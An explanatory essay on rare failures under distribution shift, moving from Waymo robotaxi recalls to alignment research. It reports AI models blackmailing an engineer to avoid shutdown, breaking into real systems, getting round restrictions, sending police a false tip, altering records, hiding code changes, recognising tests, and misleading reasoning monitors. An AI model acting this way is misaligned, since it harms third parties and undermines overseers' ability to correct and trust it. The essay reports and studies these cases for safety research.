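Quick fixes are also hard to check when failures are rare. If a fleet has one bad night every two weeks on average, a company needs 3.0 × 14 = 42 nights in a row without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that a fix has lowered the rate, by the same rule that gives the 275 million miles. If the company waits only two weeks, it has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no bad nights even if the fix does nothing.

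### One flaw, thousands of cars

Seven cars made the same mistake on 18 May because the same software was driving all of them. Human drivers also make mistakes at roadworks, but one driver's confusion does not usually mean the next will be confused too.

Suppose 100 cars pass a closure in one night and each has a 1 per cent chance of entering it. The average is one entry per night, whether or not the cars' mistakes are related. If the mistakes are independent, seven or more cars will enter on about one night in 14,000. If all the cars respond to the scene identically, no car enters on 99 nights out of 100, and all 100 enter on the remaining night. Real fleets are somewhere in between, since each car sees the scene from a different position and in different traffic.

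Shared flaws also make a good record less reassuring. If each fatal event killed three people instead of one, the same death rate would come from a third as many events, and a fleet would need three times as many failure-free miles, about 825 million, to show that its rate was below the human one. A flaw can also stay hidden until conditions change everywhere at once. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* describes a blackout in San Francisco, when Waymo had to take cars off the road because they could not handle the loss of traffic signals. A car that handles one broken traffic light well may still cause trouble if hundreds of other cars stop to request remote help at the same time.

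The same uniformity helps when a fix works. Waymo updated its driverless cars within two weeks in June, whereas nobody can change how thousands of people drive that way. But an update can spread a fault just as fast, and the cars in the school-bus recall had all received the faulty software.

### What regulators require

The federal requirements that applied in these cases mostly take effect after something has gone wrong. A standing NHTSA order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and such a report prompted the investigation of the crash that injured the child. A company that identifies a safety defect must file a recall report describing the defect, the chronology and the remedy. If it has no remedy yet, as with the floods, it must amend the report later. Most of what the public knows about Waymo's rare failures comes from these requirements, but they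 do not make companies prove in advance that a car can handle a particular rare event.

California's order goes further by requiring evidence before Waymo can return to the state's freeways. According to Potter, Waymo has to show that its driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV has not published a timetable.

The industry standard ISO 21448 covers dangers that nobody has identified in advance. Abrecht and colleagues explain that it requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable. Developers must then keep monitoring the cars in use to find new risks and check whether the original risk estimate was right.

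It is hard to say how much evidence would be enough for California. Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and it could also stage closures on a test track or in simulation. By the same formula as before, about 300 closures without an entry would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the cars enter fewer than one in 100. It would take about 30,000 to show that they enter fewer than one in 10,000. The result would apply to real freeways only if the test closures were as varied as real ones, which can include combinations of hazards that nobody thought to stage.

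## Alignment training in situations it did not cover

Alignment training teaches a model to act as its developers intend, for instance to be honest, refuse dangerous requests and accept human oversight. Developers show the model examples of good behaviour and use reinforcement learning to reward behaviour that people or another model judge to be good. This training covers a finite number of situations, so several rules of conduct can fit all of them and still lead to different behaviour in other situations.

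A wrong rule learned in training matters more when a model can take actions. Language models now run code, fill in forms and work for hours without a person checking each step, but most alignment training was originally designed for conversation.

### Losing competence or keeping it

An agent, meaning a system that chooses actions, can fail in a new setting by losing its competence or by competently pursuing the wrong goal. A delivery robot that has only driven on dry pavements may get stuck in snow, which is a loss of competence. If every parcel in its training went to the last house on the street, it may drive skilfully past the right address to the last house. This second failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated it in deep networks that learn from rewards, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They argue that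 it may be more dangerous than a loss of competence, because an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad results.

To separate the two formally, they compare two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. One is that the system pursues some goal R. The other is that it is a "device", which follows fixed reflexes d. With η for the prior weight of each goal or set of reflexes,

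p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d).

Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the system earns little reward in the new setting but p_agt(τ), the probability of its path if it is pursuing a goal, is on average greater than p_dev(τ), the probability if it is acting on reflexes. The researchers computed both in a small grid world. When a system walked efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, −log p was 14.1 for goals and 30 for reflexes, so its path was about 8 million times as probable if it was pursuing a goal. When a system wandered about after a change of starting point, the figures were 72 and 69, so its path was about 20 times as probable if it was acting on reflexes. This calculation is impractical in larger environments, where researchers have to judge from behaviour. "Goal" therefore describes what a system does and implies nothing about inner desires.

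### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

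A score alone would hardly have revealed this, because the coin often lies on the agent's way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent did so in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right after passing it, so the paper suggests that the small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

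The problem was in the training levels, where "get the coin" and "go right" always earned the same reward. The reward itself was exactly what the researchers wanted. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it, and more random placement helped further. At 2 per cent, the incentive to pursue the coin was tiny. If an agent that runs right gets a moved coin 59 per cent of the time, it loses only about 0.08 points per level on average, less than 1 per cent of the reward. Exceptions helped more here than in Waterbirds, possibly because there were 2,000 of them, compared with only 56 waterbirds on land.

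The exceptions need not cover every case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level also pursued coins elsewhere. But some tasks need more variety than others. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, and it kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

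It is also hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, so neither had learned the intended goal. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. The video generator that turned blue balls into squares showed a similar preference for colour over shape.

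In a third experiment, agents earned a reward for opening chests. Keys were useful only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training, chests were twice as common as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys became twice as common as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

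Training can also carry over too widely, not just too narrowly as it did for the agents in these games. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave people, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

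Two controls help explain the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that it did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the requests framed as educational. Further training alone therefore can't be the cause. Flawed code alone can't be either, because the educational version also contained it, so the apparent reason for writing the code made the difference.

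The leading explanation is that a language model can imitate many kinds of author, and the data shift it towards one kind. As a simplification, suppose the model initially gives a malicious author a probability of 1 in 1,000, and such an author is ten times as likely as a helpful one to leave a flaw unmentioned. The probability rises to about 50 per cent after three examples of unmentioned flaws and to 99 per cent after five. Once the malicious author is more probable, the model's answers change on every subject. If the user has asked for flawed code for a lesson, a helpful author would supply it too, so the examples favour neither author.

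OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this. It found that a pattern of activity associated with a toxic character strongly influenced the effect, and that a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it. But real training does not match the calculation exactly, since most of GPT-4o's answers remained acceptable after 6,000 examples of flawed code. A model can also learn the narrow rule "leave flaws in code", and the data do not determine how much it learns of that rule and how much of the character.

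Developers can cause the same thing by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. IBTimes UK's article *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes a November 2025 paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to the article, an experimental model trained on coding tasks used in Claude's development began to conceal its aims, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so.

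### Right actions and the reasons for them

If the apparent reason for an action affects how widely the effects of training on it spread, developers might use this to spread good behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They started with fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had behaved badly. In one, the model handles a company's email, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

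The researchers considered whether some part of Claude 4's training had rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the cause was mostly a gap in the training. The great majority of its alignment data was conversations in which the model used no tools. When given tools and a dramatic plot, it seems to have continued the story as its original training text would suggest, and that text includes science fiction with many treacherous machines. In one test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Continuing the story is a less reassuring fallback than the cautious constant predictions that Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in classifiers.

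They first tried the obvious remedy of training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of invented dilemmas like those in the tests. They also tried training on conversations in which the model advises a user who faces a dilemma. The table shows the average rate of misconduct on three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
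|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with the right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning as well | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More near-copies with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% or less |

Training on ten thousand examples of the right action helped little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Adding explanations of why the action was right helped much more. Examples of the model giving advice worked as well as the best of the test-like examples, with about 1/28 as much text, even though the model in them has no tools and nothing of its own at stake.

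On a broader automated audit, training on the near-copies did not reduce misconduct, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic had used near-copies to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. A model can learn to pass near-copies through a shortcut, such as declining to use compromising emails whenever a story offers them, without behaving better in other situations.

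It is less clear that the advice data helped because it differed from the tests. It was also prepared more carefully, with Claude rewriting each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without this rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no additional training, so the quality of the reasoning may have mattered more than the unfamiliar format. Advice about breaking rules to reach a goal also has the same moral structure as the tests, even if the format is different.

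Data even less similar to the test situations helped too. In another set of experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Adding descriptions of unused tools to existing training conversations also brought a small but significant improvement. In tests on a smaller model, the gains from the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

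### Conflicting reports on how far it carries

OpenAI had less success with documents. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports tests of midtraining, a stage between the initial training in next-word prediction and the later training in conversation and reasoning. Documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs. The two companies used different models and documents, so their results do not contradict each other, but they show that the method is not reliable in general.

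Results also varied within *Teaching Claude Why*. The near-copies without ethical reasoning and the advice without rewriting had far less effect than the best data sets. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so learning about a character had not fully led the model to adopt it.

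Progress on one test also does not rule out failures on others. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog notes the improvement on blackmail but describes new failures in other simulated jobs, including an agent that altered records and one that hid a change to code. The evidence suggests that developers can sometimes make alignment training work in situations very different from those it covered, but cannot yet predict when it will.

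### A false tip and other real incidents

In July 2026 a small Claude model sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers this and other cases, in which Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data, and bypassed limits in a tool for fetching web pages. All of the cases occurred during the company's own tests and internal work but involved real websites. Anthropic describes the impact as minimal.

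Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says the model was Claude Haiku 4.5 and its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) says the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police said their system marked the tip as spam and that nobody passed it on for investigation.

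The unfamiliar situation partly explains this. Probably few training examples combined a made-up exercise with a live police form, and the list of prohibited actions did not cover that combination. But any model trained to be honest has been exposed to the principle that one should not give the police false evidence, so honesty in conversation had not carried over to filling in a form. Haiku 4.5 was also one of the two models that Anthropic had trained on near-copies of its tests, though there is no evidence that this contributed. Unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation for the cases where models got around restrictions, because a restriction itself indicates that someone does not want the model to proceed.

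Anthropic has published more evidence about the causes of four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In July 2026 Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures, since the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. In a September assessment, it also blamed the models' recklessness in pursuing a task and their biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue.

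The researchers reached this view partly by changing the evidence at points in the original records and rerunning the models from there. If confusion fully explained the attacks, clearer evidence should have stopped them. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what Claude Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised it. The unfamiliar setting therefore explains more of Opus 4.7's behaviour than of Mythos 5's.

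The models worked skilfully for 10 to 34 hours, so these failures were not losses of competence. Anthropic also found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned exercise. One possible explanation, suggested by CoinRun, is that a sealed exercise contains nobody to harm, so "solve the exercise" and "solve the exercise without harming anyone" lead to the same actions and earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different actions only when the exercise is not sealed. This remains a conjecture, because Anthropic looked for the source of the biased reasoning in its training and found no single root cause.

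Such behaviour can also occur without a configuration error. In a similar exercise, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations.

### What a test before release can sample

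Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. None included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The company has since added one, but expects that other gaps remain.

Random sampling is unlikely to find such gaps. Suppose one job in a million puts a model in an unusual situation where it does serious harm 80 per cent of the time. A test of 100,000 randomly chosen jobs has about a 10 per cent chance of including that situation. If the test finds no harm, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the overall rate of harm is below about 3 in 100,000. Across a billion jobs, that limit would still allow almost 30,000 harmful ones.

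The 80 per cent figure is realistic for some situations. In a simulated copy of a faulty exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about that often, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in roughly 30 per cent of cases. But when Anthropic searched about 481 million records from its tests, training and other work, it found no incidents as serious as the four it already knew about, which comprised seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. The two rates do not conflict, because the records cover many models and mostly much safer tasks, and an average over all situations is a poor guide to the worst of them.

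Testers therefore construct difficult situations, but as with simulated driving, they can include only those they have thought of. The results also can't be used to estimate how often the model will misbehave in use, because the testers chose the mix of cases. Anthropic says that building tests that give a representative picture of a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem.

### When a model recognises the test

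Another problem arises if the model can tell tests from real work. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent on Anthropic's tests for misalignment because it recognised that it was being tested, which it did far better than its predecessors. This ability may be connected to its training on near-copies of such tests, which would give a model practice in recognising them as well as in behaving well.

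When a model can recognise tests, the move from testing to real use becomes a distribution shift. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it takes a situation to be a test, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, its measured rate of misconduct is 1 per cent. If it mistakes 5 per cent of real situations for tests, its rate in use is 9.5 per cent. As it gets better at telling tests from real situations, the measured rate falls towards zero while the rate in use rises towards 10 per cent.

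More tests of the same kind would only measure the 1 per cent more precisely. The bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues is also useless here, because a model that always recognises tests separates the two distributions perfectly.

Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated copies of the security incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the results don't show what the models would do on the real internet. In the original incident, Mythos 5 had wrongly stated that real systems were simulated. A developer would want a model to act the same way in simulated and real environments, but tests that the model can recognise cannot establish that it does.

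Anthropic avoids part of this difficulty by rerunning the records of incidents. The records come from security tests in which models reached real systems, and researchers can separately vary each sign that the systems were real. This method works only after someone has found the record of an incident. Anthropic also monitors models while they work, which doesn't require anyone to predict the situation. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour when it tried them on the incidents. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the repeated statements that everything was simulated misled them too.
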